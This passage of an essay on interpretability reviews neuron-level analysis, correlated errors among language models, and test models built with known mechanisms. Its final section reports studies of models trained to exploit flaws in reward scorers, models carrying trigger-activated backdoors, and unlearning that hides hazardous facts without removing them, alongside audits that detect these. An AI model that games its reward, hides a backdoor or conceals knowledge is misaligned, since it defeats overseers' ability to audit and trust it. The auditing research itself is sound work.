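Researchers turned to autoencoders partly because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. One famous neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers have to separate those concepts before they can interpret the neurons.

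In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. The paper treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as separate sides. About 90 per cent of these sides had one main job, and another 7 per cent had two related ones. In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an earlier model.

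Some of the old confusion came from looking only at what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The connection becomes clear from what the neuron contributes to the output, which is the token "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

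Cammarata gives a similar example. An automated tool listed unrelated functions for a neuron associated with the Titanic, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. In both cases, the apparent mixture came at least partly from the method rather than the model.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's follow-up, used ablation to study a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The team also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. With a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text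 with 95 per cent accuracy. That test is fairly easy, and Heap's results with random networks show that such scores can mean little. More impressively, activity simulated from the descriptions undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron.

The group inneratom-ai (2026) soon replied with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person following a large model's calculation would therefore have far more to read. This counts against the claim that large models are easy to understand as a whole, but it doesn't show that any one neuron mixes unrelated concepts.

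inneratom-ai also found that, in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons came from sorting the tokens beforehand. Expert neurons look selective in that their strongest activations fall on few different tokens. When the group sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The router is part of the model, so this selectivity isn't an artifact, but attributing it to the neurons would be a mistake. The group had not yet tried this on the model that Goodfire used, where they expect the router to depend less on which token it receives.

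Unlike learned features, neurons and attention heads don't depend on a method, so two laboratories can study the same neuron without first matching their lists. The laboratories can still disagree about what it does. Cammarata says the 90 per cent depends on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one thing. Ablation can show that a neuron affects the word "John", but people have to decide whether handling the names of a password tool and a Gospel writer counts as one function or two. If an autoencoder and a study of single neurons identified the same concept, and changing it had the expected effect, that would be better evidence than agreement between two autoencoders, because the methods share fewer assumptions.

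### When models are wrong together

People also compare language models to learn about the world. If three models from different companies give the same answer, their agreement may look like the agreement between Hacking's two micrographs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how far this holds by studying wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

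In one striking case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, or some 3,100, and they chose the same wrong answer on all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. By the argument from coincidence, the models almost certainly had something in common that made them answer alike. The argument is sound here, but the models agreed for some reason other than their answers being true.

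Skaer's two microscopes imaged the same slice of the platelet he wanted to know about. Language models, by contrast, are trained on much of the same writing, which can be wrong about the things it describes. If a false date appears on a thousand websites, models from every company may repeat it. Their agreement is then good evidence of what people have written, but it is evidence about the world only to the extent that the writing is reliable.

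*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined names that models made up when writing in the programming language Rust. It found that 55 per cent of the nonexistent modules came from more than one model, compared with 25 per cent of the other invented items. The study suggests that gaps in the training data led different models to make the same mistakes about modules.

Shared errors persist in recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By a standard formula, *n* judges with average correlation ρ carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which for these three is

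3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

The experiment didn't identify the cause. Besides shared data, the cause could also be mistakes in the answer key. Suppose two judges are each right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, and 4 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong. Both judges will usually be marked wrong on those items, so their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.40. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels made little difference to their estimate for weaker models, but those models make so many real errors that a few false ones hardly matter. For very accurate models, researchers need to check the key before attributing correlated errors to the training data.

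A vote among models helps less than people might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For nearly every question, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote couldn't show which one. Correlations between pairs of models also don't reliably predict how often all the models will fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 missed the same 17. The pairwise correlations had predicted about eight such problems.

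Choosing a checker from a different family of models sounds like a good remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept a share *p* of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.36, the rate of shared false beliefs is 9.8 per cent. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2 per cent, while lowering *p* to 0.15 instead reduces it to 6.8 per cent. Choosing a more accurate checker can therefore help more than choosing a more different one. In their tests on 15 open models, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method, but shared false beliefs fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, shared false beliefs rose slightly.

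Gorbett and colleagues also used probes to read each model's verdict from its internal values instead of its text. The probes shared fewer errors, 9.1 per cent instead of 13.3, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text. Two models that have learned the same mistakes are therefore not independent instruments, even when their verdicts are read from their internal values.

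Variety still has some value. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for variety with equally capable groups. The varied groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten tests, by 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions. The gain is modest, and for most factual questions a reliable document or a measurement will add more than another model.

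### Models built to a design

The closest counterpart to Hacking's grid is a language model whose mechanism somebody chose in advance. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network that most language models use. One such program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter *x* by marking each token 1 if it is an *x* and 0 if it isn't, then averaging the marks. In the compiled network, a layer of neurons marks the tokens and an attention head averages the marks.

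Researchers can then try an interpretability method on the network and check whether it finds those parts. They can count the real parts it misses, such as the attention head, and the parts it includes that the program never uses, as Nobert's customers could count the lines in a band.

However, Tracr gives each program variable its own place in the compiled network, whereas training tends to spread information around. A method could do well on compiled networks and fail on trained ones, just as a lens that resolves ruled glass may do badly on liver. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues tried to close this gap with InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that they trained to follow known programs. During training, they swapped internal values between runs and corrected the network whenever its output didn't change as the program required. They also discouraged parts of the network outside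 the program from affecting the output. The resulting networks have known circuits and more realistic weights than compiled ones, and they used these networks to compare circuit-finding methods.

InterpBench's training swaps values between runs, which is activation patching, so its networks learn to respond correctly to the kind of intervention that many of the methods use. A method based on patching may therefore do better on them than on an ordinary model, much as a lens's distortions could go unnoticed if the same lens both shrank and enlarged a drawing. The work on XOR also suggests that even when one algorithm is built into a network, another may pass the same tests.

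Larger models can serve as known specimens if researchers plant a trait in them. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internals and its training data, while the team that failed could only prompt it. The result is encouraging, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. Since the successful teams had both kinds of access, we also can't tell how much they owed to interpretability methods and how much to searching the data.

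Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to look for planted traits, including backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. They compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original, and report that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. This is a good control, like Nanninga's comparison of fixed and unfixed bacteria, but it requires a copy of the model without the trait, and nobody has one if the trait arose during the model's original training.

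Whether success with planted traits carries over to ordinary models depends on how similar planted and natural traits are inside the model. Shone and Dunlap found that this late training reuses functions the neurons already had, so a planted trait may look much like a natural one. But researchers usually plant a trait through brief training on narrow material, which could make it easier to find than one the model picked up gradually from varied text.

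The makers of such a model also know less about it than the maker of a grid knows about the grid, because they know what they trained it to do but didn't choose the numbers inside it. The same study examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about computer security. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the training methods they tested appear to have hidden the facts without removing them. Someone could easily have used those models as specimens known to lack the facts, and so judged a method mistaken for correctly finding them.
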